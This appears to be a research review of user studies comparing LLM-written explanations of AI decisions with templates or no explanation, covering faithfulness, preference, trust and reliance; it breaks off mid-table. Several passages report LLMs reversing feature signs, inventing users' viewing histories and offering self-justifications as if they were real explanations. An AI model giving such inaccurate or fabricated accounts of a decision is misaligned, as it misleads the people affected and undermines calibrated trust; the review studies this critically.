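# User studies of LLM-written explanations compared with templates or no explanation: preference, trust and task performance

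## The explanations, the baselines and the measures

Software now estimates who will repay a loan, recommends products and answers exam questions, often without giving reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that looks for ways to give people those reasons. For years, its explanations were mostly charts, tables of scores, or fixed sentences with blanks for a program to fill in. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can put the reasons into ordinary prose instead. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when an AI system helps decide on their credit, schooling or employment.

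User studies compare how people respond to LLM-written explanations with how they respond to templates or no explanation. Whether people like the text is easier to measure than whether they make better decisions or trust the system when it deserves trust. The central question is whether liking an explanation is related to either of those outcomes.

### Three kinds of text under one name

An LLM explanation is any text in which an LLM explains or justifies an AI system's output. The studies use the term for three different things.

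A *narrated attribution* is an LLM's prose description of a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input pushed another model's prediction up or down. For example, one model predicts whether a loan applicant is a good risk, a standard method computes the scores, and the LLM turns them into prose. The LLM has no part in the prediction, but its text can still give indirect information about how the prediction arose, and anyone with the scores can check the text against them.

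A *justification* argues for an answer without reporting how the system computed it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1 answer science problems and DeepSeek V3 write the case for those answers. V3 had no access to R1's workings, so its text could only concern the merits of the answer. Researchers disagree about justifications that a model writes for its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls them "exoplanations" and treats passing them off as real explanations as a dark pattern, meaning a design that misleads users. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, presents evidence that a model's explanation of itself helps an observer predict its behaviour, though in some cases the explanation led every predictor in the test to the wrong guess. The two positions are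 compatible, because a self-justification can indicate how a model tends to behave even if it doesn't record how the model computed its answer.

A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The model uses the trace as input when it generates the answer, so of the three, only the trace is part of the process that produced the output. People therefore tend to read traces as accounts of where an answer came from, which Palod and colleagues call "provenance explanations". Palod and colleagues doubt this reading, citing earlier work in which models answered correctly even though their traces did not match their computations or made no sense to a human reader. Most users never see a raw trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show something closer to a summary, which changes the text further.

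*Faithfulness* is the usual word for how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. A narrated attribution can be unfaithful if the scores don't accurately reflect what the model did or if the prose doesn't accurately describe the scores.

### One loan applicant, two texts

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives the scores for one applicant from German Credit, a widely used public dataset of a thousand loan applications.

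| Input | Applicant's value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

A positive score here pushes toward *bad* credit. The five add up to −0.09, and the model predicts good credit. (The paper's own caption calls this a high-risk prediction, apparently a slip. The direction of these scores is easy to lose.)

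Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from a base value, the output expected when nothing is known about the applicant, and adds the inputs one at a time until it reaches the actual output. Each input's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order because the change can depend on which inputs were added earlier.

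Take a model with two inputs. Suppose the estimated chance of bad credit is 0.30 with nothing known, 0.40 with only the amount, 0.25 with only the age, and 0.25 with both. The amount adds 0.10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is +0.05. Age subtracts 0.05 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its score is −0.10. Together they make −0.05, exactly the distance from 0.30 to 0.25. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and in general it reads

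f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is the base value and the other terms are the scores of the M inputs.

The arithmetic is exact, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the scores depend on how someone decides what the model's output would be with an input "not known". Other methods give different scores. LIME, the main alternative, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for cases close to the one in question. On a dataset of 32,581 loan applications, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found that SHAP and LIME largely agreed on which inputs mattered but only weakly on their order. They write that a set of scores is evidence about a model, not an exact record of it.

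A templated explanation fills fixed sentences with these values:

> Prediction: good credit. Credit amount (3,632 euros) raised the bad-credit score by 0.13. Age (22) lowered the bad-credit score by 0.12. Housing (rents) lowered the bad-credit score by 0.04. Purpose (car) lowered the bad-credit score by 0.03. Sex (female) lowered the bad-credit score by 0.03.

A narrated attribution of the same scores might go like this:

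> The model rates this applicant a good credit risk. The size of her loan, 3,632 euros, counted against her because it raises some doubt about repayment, but her age, 22, almost offset that. Renting her home and wanting the money for a car tipped the balance in her favour, and her recorded sex helped slightly.

The second text is easier to follow. "Although" and "because" connect the inputs, and the reader learns that age nearly offset the loan. With the template, she has to work this out by subtraction. This is what Cedro and Martens want from a narrative, which should have a beginning, middle and end, connectives, and explicit cause and effect. But the narrated text omits the scores and adds an unsupported claim. The scores show that the amount pushed the prediction toward bad credit, but not why, so "doubt about repayment" is a guess.

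In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) call such guesses assumptions. They check the rest of a narrative for correct rank (the inputs' order of importance), sign (the direction of each input's effect) and value (the applicant's own details).

Sign errors are the most worrying, because a reversed sign turns a point in someone's favour into a point against them. Cedro and Martens print several LLM texts about this same applicant, with loan duration in place of loan purpose, and some contain this error. In one, GPT-4.1 gives her youth, her renting, her sex and the loan duration as reasons to think her a bad risk, although all four scores point the other way. Cedro and Martens grade the texts on narrative form, which does not measure whether the content is correct.

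Part of the cause seems to be that LLMs tend to write what sounds plausible. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs of the scores before giving them to four LLMs, so that a faithful text would have made absurd claims, such as that goals harmed a football team's chance of an award. The LLMs reported between 15 and 31 percent of the signs in their original direction instead of the reversed one they were given.

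With unaltered scores, the same four LLMs got at least 96 percent of the signs right, but some models are less reliable. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable decisions across four datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6 percent of the signs right, while the two smallest models got 71 and 76 percent. Most of the sign errors presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision, which they call a "plausible falsehood". Pratama and Tseng describe a case in which an even smaller model reversed the signs of three of its four inputs, although the prompt had stated them. A user study that does not check its narratives may therefore measure how people respond to false explanations.

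Templates can also mislead readers. In Cedro and Martens's comparison, the template follows a prediction of good credit with the statement that the credit amount had "a positive influence on the prediction". Most people would take that to mean the amount made good credit more likely, but it made it less likely. The wording matches the sign of the score, but readers can misinterpret it if they don't know which outcome the score refers to.

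### What to compare the text with

The simplest comparison is with an *answer-only baseline*, in which people see the AI's output without an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares LLM answers with and without explanations. This comparison tests whether having an explanation helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the LLM's writing, since the same information in a chart might have helped as much.

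An LLM narrative and a chart of the scores usually differ in content as well as medium. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, for instance, gave their LLMs the average value of each input as well as the scores, so a narrative could mention that a loan was larger than usual, which a plain bar chart of the scores would not show. Only a comparison with a template that has the same content can test whether the LLM's wording makes the difference, and even then the LLM text may have a different effect because it is longer.

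Comparing LLM explanations with human-written ones, rather than with templates or no explanation, tests whether the LLM does as well as a person would. But human-written explanations can also contain errors. When Ichmoukhamedov's research team wrote 60 narratives themselves, an automatic check flagged eight for errors of rank or sign, and seven of those contained real mistakes or ambiguities.

*Placebic* text has the form of an explanation but carries no useful information. The term comes from a 1978 psychology paper by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. Cedro and Martens wrote an example to expose weaknesses in standard measures of text quality: "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, used a milder one, an opening line in which the AI assistant claims to have thought carefully. Some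 trust studies have compared placebic text with real explanations. If people trust a system equally after either, the content of the explanation is not the reason for their trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used a similar baseline, the random explanation, which points to particular inputs but has no connection to how the model works.

### What to measure

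*Preference* is which text people choose or rank higher. *Stated trust* is what they report on a rating scale. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a comparison of rules, visuals and language, used a trust questionnaire with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reversed the scoring of some items so that a higher total always meant more trust. People also use rating scales to report how well they feel they have understood, and both kinds of rating can be sincere but mistaken.

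Measuring *tested understanding* requires questions with right answers, such as which input mattered most. A stricter version, *simulatability*, is whether a person who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do with a new or altered case.

*Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. *Reliance* is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, or how often they switch to the AI's answer after first giving their own. *Overreliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Whether more reliance is good depends on which answers people accept, so the most informative measure is *discrimination*, the rate of accepting correct AI answers minus the rate of accepting incorrect ones.

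Two imaginary readers show how far these measures can diverge. Each judges whether a series of AI answers is right.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct AI answers | 90% | 70% |
| Accepts incorrect AI answers | 80% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 40 points |
| Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right nine times in ten | 83% | 70% |

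When the AI is nearly always right, a reader who accepts almost every answer can score higher than one who is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A study with a very accurate AI can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful. Palod and colleagues guarded against this by showing each participant four correct answers and four incorrect ones. They also chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of their participants, who were high-school graduates. People who can solve a problem themselves have little use for the explanation, so their results are weak evidence of its effect.

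Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. If the AI is right half the time, Reader A's overreliance is 80 percent and her false trust is 47 percent.

*Calibrated trust* means that a person's degree of confidence in the AI matches how often it is right. Someone who reports 80 percent confidence in a batch of answers is well calibrated if about 80 percent of them are correct.

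### Who sees what

In a *between-subject* design, each person sees one condition. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions: the bare answer, the trace, its summary, a justification, and a text with arguments on both sides. In a *within-subject* design, each person sees several conditions. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, collected trust ratings in two stages to see how an explanation changed a person's view of an answer. Within-subject designs need fewer participants because individual differences in how trusting people are largely cancel out, but what people see first can affect how they judge what comes next. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe experiments in economics and psychology where the two designs gave similar results and others where they did not.

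Viewing options side by side can produce different preferences from viewing them separately. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people named a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one candidate offered less if it was the experienced one, $26,800 against $32,700. Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that a grade average is easy to judge alone, but it is hard to tell whether 70 programs is a lot without seeing the other candidate's 10.

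An explanation's fluency, like the 70 programs in the salary experiment, may be hard to judge without a comparison. A template can read well until an LLM's version appears beside it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern when 99 people judged AI-suggested news headlines that came with various justifications or none. When participants rated the responses one by one, their trust did not differ significantly across responses (p = 0.60). When they ranked the responses against each other, nearly every pair differed, and deliberately false justifications ranked below honest ones. The side-by-side view may not account for all of this, because most single ratings were near the top of the scale and a ranking forces people to separate responses they might have scored equally. The salary experiment avoids this problem because everyone answered in dollars.

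Hsee and colleagues note that people who judge several options one at a time remember the earlier ones and can still compare them, so the purest separate evaluation gives each person a single option. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, leaves open whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. For explanations, the better test depends partly on whose choice is at stake. A bank choosing between two styles of letter can compare them side by side, but an applicant receives only one letter.

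## Whether readers prefer LLM text to templated text

Two studies of film recommendations suggest that people tend to prefer an LLM's text to a template when they see the two side by side. But the LLM texts also contained details that the templates lacked, so it is hard to tell whether readers liked the writing or the extra material.

Most of this research concerns recommender systems, which suggest films, products or restaurants. Templated explanations are common in these systems, usually some version of "because you liked this other film".

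### One recommendation, three texts

Albert, Balfroid and colleagues (2024), in *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*, used a recommender based on a graph that links films to their genres, decades and sequels, and users to the films they have watched. Each recommendation comes with a path through the graph from a watched film to the new one, and the template turns that path into a sentence. In the paper's example, the template's explanation for recommending *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 1* is that it "is from decade Movies of the 2010s like 'A Quiet Place'", a horror film.

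Participants compared the template with two LLM texts. For the first, a rewording, the researchers gave the LLM the template's sentence and told it to explain the recommendation in one paragraph, in layman's terms. For the second, they gave it the same instruction with a list of links from the graph instead.

The rewording makes it possible to look at wording and content separately. It starts from the same facts as the template, so a preference for it over the template would suggest that people like how LLMs write. An LLM also wrote the graph-based text, with the same instruction but different facts, so a preference between the two LLM texts would point to content. In the example, the template gives one weak reason, a shared decade. The graph has more than a dozen links, including one showing that *Mockingjay* follows *Catching Fire*, which is a much better reason to recommend it to anyone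 who has seen the earlier film.

Twenty-five AI researchers at a workshop rated the texts on seven goals, such as transparency and trust. They rated the graph-based text highest on all seven and overall, and said it was often more detailed and more pleasant to read. An LLM also wrote the reworded text, so the graph-based text's higher ratings suggest that content partly explains the preference.

Albert and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because 25 people are too few and their ratings varied widely. The rewording is also an imperfect control. The LLMs often added details that were not in the graph, and if they also did so in the rewordings, the template and the rewording differ in content. As one remedy, Albert and colleagues propose replacing film titles with numbered labels, so that the LLM cannot use information about the films from its training.

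### Three kinds of template

In 2024, Lubos, Tran and colleagues ran a larger comparison, *LLM-generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, which Sasai (2025) summarises in slides of the same title. The 97 participants were in three groups, one for each common type of recommender, and each participant compared a templated explanation with an LLM explanation. One group's templates cited genres the user liked, another's cited films the user had rated and the opinions of people with similar taste, and the third's cited wishes the user had stated, such as an action film directed by Steven Spielberg with Harrison Ford. Simple algorithms chose the films, and a small LLM, Llama 2 13B, wrote its explanations from the same input as the templates.

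Participants said which explanation they preferred, if either. They also rated, on five-point scales, how understandable each explanation was, how much it helped them evaluate the film, and how satisfied they were with the recommendation. Some questions went to only one group, such as the question about trust in the system, which went to the group that saw genre templates. Participants clearly tended to prefer the LLM text and rated it higher on almost every measure. Sasai gives no percentages or effect sizes, so the summary doesn't show how strong the preference was.

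Participants who preferred one of the explanations then rated its characteristics. They rated the LLM texts highly on creativity, detail and attention to the reader's preferences, and poorly on length. Detail adds length, but readers may have wanted the same detail in fewer words.

One pair of texts, for the film *Legends of the Fall*, shows what participants were choosing between. The template has 34 words and gives two reasons: the user likes romance, drama, war films and westerns, and the film resembles others the user has liked. The LLM text has 68 words, but only its first sentence explains the recommendation, and that sentence leaves out the westerns and the resemblance to earlier films. The rest summarizes the plot, wrongly mentioning two brothers instead of three, and describes the film as "sure to captivate you". Someone who prefers this text may prefer a description of the film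 to a reason for recommending it, which is sensible when choosing what to watch but doesn't mean the text is a better explanation.

Both studies let people compare the texts directly. People might have preferred the LLM text by a smaller margin if they had judged each text separately, as the headline experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests.

### Larger studies without a template

Two larger studies avoided the side-by-side problem by giving each participant only one kind of explanation. Neither had a template.

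In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) recruited 326 students and staff at a French-speaking Belgian university. Their recommender treats every user as a mixture of five user types. Each type has a predicted rating for every film, and the user's predicted rating is the average of these, weighted by the user's share of each type. A user who is 60 percent a type that would give a film 4.5 and 40 percent a type that would give it 3.5 has a predicted rating of 4.1. For three of the four groups of participants, an LLM wrote explanations of at most two sentences. It used the user types and weights for one group, films the user had liked for another, and both for the third. The fourth group got the recommendation and a synopsis with no explanation.

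All four groups gave their opinions of the recommended film, and their answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.643). This is the study's only comparison with no explanation, because people who had not seen an explanation could not rate one. The three groups that saw explanations gave them a median of 4 out of 5 on every question. Readers evidently found the texts agreeable, but they might have given a template a 4 as well.

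The three LLM texts differed only slightly from each other. Participants found the text based on liked films more transparent than the text based on user types, although this recommender does not directly use liked films when it picks new ones. This may be partly because the researchers had told the LLM not to mention the weights of the user types. The text based on user types often consisted of praise, such as recommending *Jurassic Park* for its "epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition", and several participants commented that such text could apply to any film or any user. The text that combined both sources did worst on satisfaction, and some readers could not see how the films it mentioned were connected.

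In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) assigned 759 people in the United States to one of three groups. The first group saw no explanation, the second saw a generic GPT-4 Turbo text about the recommended film alone, and the third saw a contextualized text that connected the film to others the participant had watched. Both kinds of LLM text had a limit of 100 words and were similar in length. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

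| What participants rated | No explanation | Generic LLM text | Contextualized LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scope for feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Help in deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The generic text did no better than no explanation on the first three rows. It did worse on willingness to watch, but that difference is no longer significant in a regression that accounts for each person giving several ratings. In the same regression, the contextualized text scored about 0.4 points higher than no explanation on the first row and about 0.3 points higher on willingness to watch, but was not reliably better on the other two rows.

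This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people like LLM prose for its own sake. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both texts at about the same length, and only the one that contained information about the reader raised the ratings. The study cannot rule out that a generic template would have done even worse than the other text.

Participants who saw no explanation (first column) still gave an average rating of 4.94 to statements such as "the text helps me to trust the recommendation". Feng and colleagues suspect that participants judged the film and the text together, and their interviews support this. A high rating for an explanation can therefore partly reflect what the participant thought of the film.

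### Length and detail

Templates tend to be short, and short texts may do badly whether or not an LLM writes them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether LLMs can replace human raters of explanations, but its human ratings are useful here. One LLM explained film recommendations using 18 different prompts, and 216 people rated texts from five of those prompts on six measures, including satisfaction and persuasiveness. Each person saw texts from only one prompt.

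The same LLM, not a template, wrote the paper's "baseline" texts, but it worked from the graph path alone, so they contain roughly what a template would. They averaged about 28 lemmas (dictionary forms of words), usually in a single sentence. They had the lowest average score, 3.12 out of 5, while the other four kinds of LLM text scored between 3.49 and 3.63. A template that scores below an LLM text may therefore do so because of its content rather than because it is a template.

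Ratings also rose with word count. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.458. Texts that were harder to read got higher ratings (the correlation with a standard reading-ease score was −0.307), which is evidence against the idea that people preferred LLM text because it reads easily. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that both people and LLMs seem to give higher ratings to denser, more detailed text.

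The correlation between word count and ratings is weaker evidence that length affects them than it appears. The baseline texts were the shortest and had the lowest ratings, so they would raise the correlation even if length made no difference among the other texts. They also contained different information from the others.

Maehigashi and Yamada, in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, varied the length of AI explanations in Japanese for a task in which people chose between routes. Explanations of 300 and 1,000 characters led to more acceptance than explanations of 50 characters, but 100 and 300 characters had about the same effect. Very short explanations seem to be at a disadvantage that a little more text removes. Acceptance isn't the same as preference, but if the pattern also holds for preference, a template of a single brief clause would suffer from its length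 and a template of several sentences might not.

Another approach is to hold length steady and change the content. Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026), in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, did this with restaurant recommendations and 1,363 participants, who answered on behalf of their closest friend. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations. The working-paper version, *Interpretable Recommendations and User-Centric Explanations*, gives their lengths as 60 to 68 words. The texts differed in the evidence they cited, and a control group saw no explanation. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the restaurant matched their friend's interests, participants gave these average answers:

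| Evidence in the text | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.77 |
| The three features with the largest positive SHAP scores | 4.83 |
| Similar restaurants the friend had liked | 5.47 |
| The tastes of the friend's own friends | 5.48 |
| The restaurants and features that mattered most in the new recommender | 5.82 |

Explanations of about the same length from the same LLM had scores that differed by a full point, so content clearly matters. One was hardly better than no explanation.

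However, the winning explanation's lead may partly reflect how the scenario was worded. In the example that Leng and colleagues print, participants had already read that the friend's two favourite restaurants offer chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere. The winning explanation mentions all three, while the SHAP-based one mostly mentions other things, such as free WiFi and a lively bar. Participants could therefore see that the winning explanation matched the scenario. The SHAP-based explanation scored nearly as high on whether it helped the friend understand the basis of the recommendation (5.64 against 5.83, not a significant difference), and well above the other two.

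### Facts from outside the source

Readers can also like false details. The best-rated texts in the study by Wardatzky and colleagues came from a prompt that described the user as someone with no knowledge of recommender systems and asked for an explanation that would make the system more transparent. The prompt included neither the user's viewing history nor the path through the graph, so the LLM made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. These texts averaged 3.63, half a point above the baseline texts, which reported the real path.

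The participants were judging recommendations meant for someone else. A real user knows what she has watched and would be more likely to notice an invented history, so the result is less alarming for a streaming service. The ratings are still an unreliable measure of quality, because people gave their highest marks to explanations that could not have been accurate.

Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, show how an LLM can make a recommendation look more personal than it is. They compared templates modelled on those of Lubos and colleagues with texts from four LLM prompts, for both music and films. GPT-4.1-mini scored all the texts and had also written many of them, so the scores are not evidence of what people prefer, but they do show where an LLM text's advantage can come from.

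One of the recommenders suggested the most popular items to everyone. For this recommender, an accurate template can give only the item's popularity as the reason, and the judge gave these templates an average of 1.93 out of 5 for music and 2.34 for films. LLM texts scored above 4 when the prompt included the user's profile. These texts connected the item to the user's tastes, although the recommender had not used those tastes to choose it.

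Another recommender did use each person's history, but through numerical factors with no obvious meaning. When the prompt left out the user's profile, GPT-4.1-mini's texts scored 3.62 for music and 3.68 for films, slightly below the template's 3.71 for both. With the profile, they scored between 4.2 and 4.5. For this judge, the LLM's wording alone was no improvement on the template, but adding information about the user raised the scores considerably.

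### Separating wording from content

Whether readers want the wording or the content of LLM explanations affects how much a service has to spend. Feng and colleagues estimate that 50 LLM explanations a day for each of Netflix's roughly 300 million subscribers would cost about $2.7 million a day with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. If readers mainly want more facts, a fuller template could supply them for almost nothing, and none would be made up. If they want the prose, the service would need an LLM.

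The experiment that would settle this needs four texts. Albert and colleagues had three of them.

| | Template | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Few facts | Template from one path | Rewording of the template |
| Many facts | Missing | Text written from the graph |

The missing text is a long template that states the same facts as the graph-based LLM text in fixed sentences. With all four texts, researchers could compare template and LLM at each level of content, and measure how much readers gain from extra facts when the method of writing stays the same. They would need to check every LLM text against its source and remove any added claims. They would also need to match text lengths within each level, to avoid the usual comparison of a one-line template with a paragraph. Some participants should see one text alone and others the texts together.

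Even then, the LLM text and the template would not match perfectly. Words such as "because" and "although" help LLM text read well, but they also add claims about how the facts are related, which gives the LLM text slightly more content than the template. Removing them would spoil the prose, so a reasonable compromise is to allow a connective only where the source supports it.

None of these studies compared LLM text with templated text of the same length and content. Feng and colleagues and Leng and colleagues kept length about equal, but an LLM wrote every explanation. The two studies in which people judged templates did not match length or content. Leng and colleagues describe a template version of their explanations, which puts the same evidence into fixed sentences without an LLM. They point out that it would separate the effect of the evidence from that of the language model, but it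 was not one of the five conditions their participants saw.

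## Ratings of understanding and trust

People can like an explanation without feeling that it makes an AI system clearer or more trustworthy. Researchers usually measure perceived understanding and trust by asking how much people agree with statements such as "I understand how the model works". Both ratings tend to rise when LLM text accompanies or replaces a chart, though understanding rises more consistently than trust.

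Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) ran an early pilot, reported in *LLMs for XAI*, with 20 people recruited online. Participants saw explanations of six predictions, three about house prices and three about students' school performance. They saw each prediction twice, once with a bar chart of SHAP scores and once with an LLM-written narrative of those scores. Twelve people preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and four had no preference. Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

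| What people rated | Narrative | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Their own understanding of the algorithm | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| Usefulness | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| Help in knowing when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| Clarity | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| Level of detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

The comparison favored the narratives, because the researchers had generated 180 of them and used the ones they rated best. The third row is the most interesting, since knowing when to trust an algorithm is close to calibrated trust. But the LLM had received only the three most important inputs for each prediction, with their scores and average values, and no information about how often the algorithm was wrong. Readers could judge whether the reasons sounded sensible, but they seem to have believed that the narratives also helped them know when to trust the algorithm.

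### Seven charts with and without text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a much larger experiment and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They showed 128 people seven images of the kind XAI tools produce. One ranked the inputs to a credit model, another showed the SHAP scores for one patient's predicted risk of death, and a third was a photograph of a circuit board with a suspected defect highlighted in yellow.

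Each participant viewed the seven charts twice, once with only a short description of the scenario and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol underneath. Half saw the texts in the first round and half in the second. After each chart, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction.

| Average rating | Chart only | Chart and LLM text | Estimated rise |
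|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The increases were similar (0.43 and 0.30) in an earlier run with 63 other participants and texts written by GPT-4o.

The effect varied between people, which the averages don't show. The median rise was 0.14 for both understanding and trust, equivalent to raising one of the seven ratings by one point. About 56 percent of people reported better understanding with the text, 19 percent reported no change and 26 percent reported worse understanding.

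People who seldom used XAI tools gained the most on both ratings. In the sample, 59 percent said they used such tools at least weekly, so a less experienced public might gain more. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who already rates a chart 4 or 5 has little room to go up. Ratings also tended to rise most for the charts that people found hardest. Understanding rose by 0.53 for the circuit board and by 0.41 for a "beeswarm" plot, which shows the SHAP scores of a whole dataset as a cloud of coloured dots.

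### What the text added

This experiment had no template condition. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each text in six parts, including what the AI was for, what type of chart this was, how to read it and what it showed in this case. Much of this content is the same for every chart of a given type, so a fixed caption saying that yellow marks the suspicious area might have helped people just as much with the circuit board. The study therefore supports adding an explanation to a chart, but not necessarily using an LLM to write it.

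Some of the texts also gave people a direct reason to trust the technology. The prompt told the LLM to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the circuit-board text stated that such heatmaps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This figure promotes the tool but does not explain the prediction. When Truss and colleagues excluded the two scenarios with favourable figures, understanding still rose by 0.31 and trust by 0.21.

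The reading times make it harder to believe that people learned a lot from the texts. The circuit-board text has about 200 words, which most people need more than half a minute to read. Half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings, yet this chart had the largest gains. Across all seven charts, the median time was only 1.4 seconds longer with the text than without it.

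Many people must have skimmed. They may have found the one sentence they needed, or simply been reassured that there was an explanation. In the earlier run, with GPT-4o, the median time nearly doubled when people were given an explanation, from 21 to 41 seconds, but ratings rose only slightly more than in the later run. Reading for longer doesn't seem to have made people feel they understood much more.

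### Does understanding lead to trust?

Truss and colleagues also wanted to know whether the text raised trust by raising perceived understanding. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the rise in trust into a part that goes along with the rise in understanding and a part that is left over. For each person, they averaged the seven ratings with and without the text and took the difference. Then they fitted a line to the 128 pairs of differences:

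change in trust = 0.016 + 0.682 × change in understanding

(The full formula also adjusts for how highly each person rated their understanding in general, which made almost no difference.)

Understanding rose by 0.351 on average, so 0.239 points (0.682 × 0.351) of the total 0.255-point rise in trust went along with higher understanding. The remaining 0.016 is indistinguishable from zero. To see how much the 0.239 could vary by chance, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of 128 from their participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated it each time. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 0.115 to 0.380.

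The researchers controlled when each person saw the text, so they can say that it raised both ratings. They did not control understanding, so the analysis can't show that people trusted the models more because they understood them better. The figure of 0.682 comes from comparing people whose understanding rose a lot with people whose understanding rose a little, and these people may differ in other ways. Someone who finds the text impressive, or who rewards apparent effort, will probably raise both ratings. People also answered both questions right after each chart, which makes it easy to answer one like the other.

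Trust could also come first, if people who feel good about a system are quicker to say that they understand it. A rough check of this order, using the same method and the published averages and spreads, attributes about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in understanding to higher trust. Assuming that understanding comes first leaves less unexplained, but neither calculation can establish which order is correct.

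Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish a causal mechanism, because they measured understanding without manipulating it. A better test would change understanding directly, for example by teaching half the participants to read the charts, checking that they had learned, and then measuring trust.

Even if a causal link were proven, the experiment could not show whether the trust was deserved. Well-founded trust would rise for good predictions and fall for bad ones, but the experiment did not separate good predictions from bad, and participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was right. Three of the seven charts described how a model behaves in general, so they offered no particular prediction to trust or doubt.

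### A dashboard for students

In a smaller study, people's opinion of a system improved but their understanding of it hardly changed. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025) tested explanations and recommendations for a dashboard that shows students how well they have mastered the skills in a course. Twelve people with university teaching experience judged three versions in random order: the dashboard alone, the dashboard with text written by human teachers, and the dashboard with text written by an LLM, Qwen 32B.

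After each version, participants filled in a questionnaire about trust in automated systems, with questions on whether they understood what the system was supposed to do and how well it performed. Ratings of understanding were about the same for all three versions. Ratings of performance were 0.96 standard deviations higher with the LLM's text than with the teachers' text, a large difference.

The educators were also more satisfied with the LLM's text than with the teachers', by 0.95 standard deviations for the recommendations and 1.34 for the explanations of skills. The gaps between the LLM version and the bare dashboard were larger (3.65 and 2.20), but they mean little because the bare dashboard had no recommendations or explanations.

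This doesn't fit well with the idea that people trust a system more because they understand it better. But twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and understanding what a dashboard is for differs from understanding how a model works. Deriyeva and Paassen describe the LLM's texts as more extensive and detailed, so length may again explain part of the preference. The judges were teachers looking at invented students' results, and actual students might be less patient with a long text.

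### Trust without a comparison

In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, everyone eventually saw charts with and without text and could compare them. The first round is a stricter test, because by then 64 people had seen only charts with text and the other 64 only charts without it.

| First round only | Chart only | Chart and LLM text | Rise | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.56 | 3.91 | 0.35 | 0.004 |
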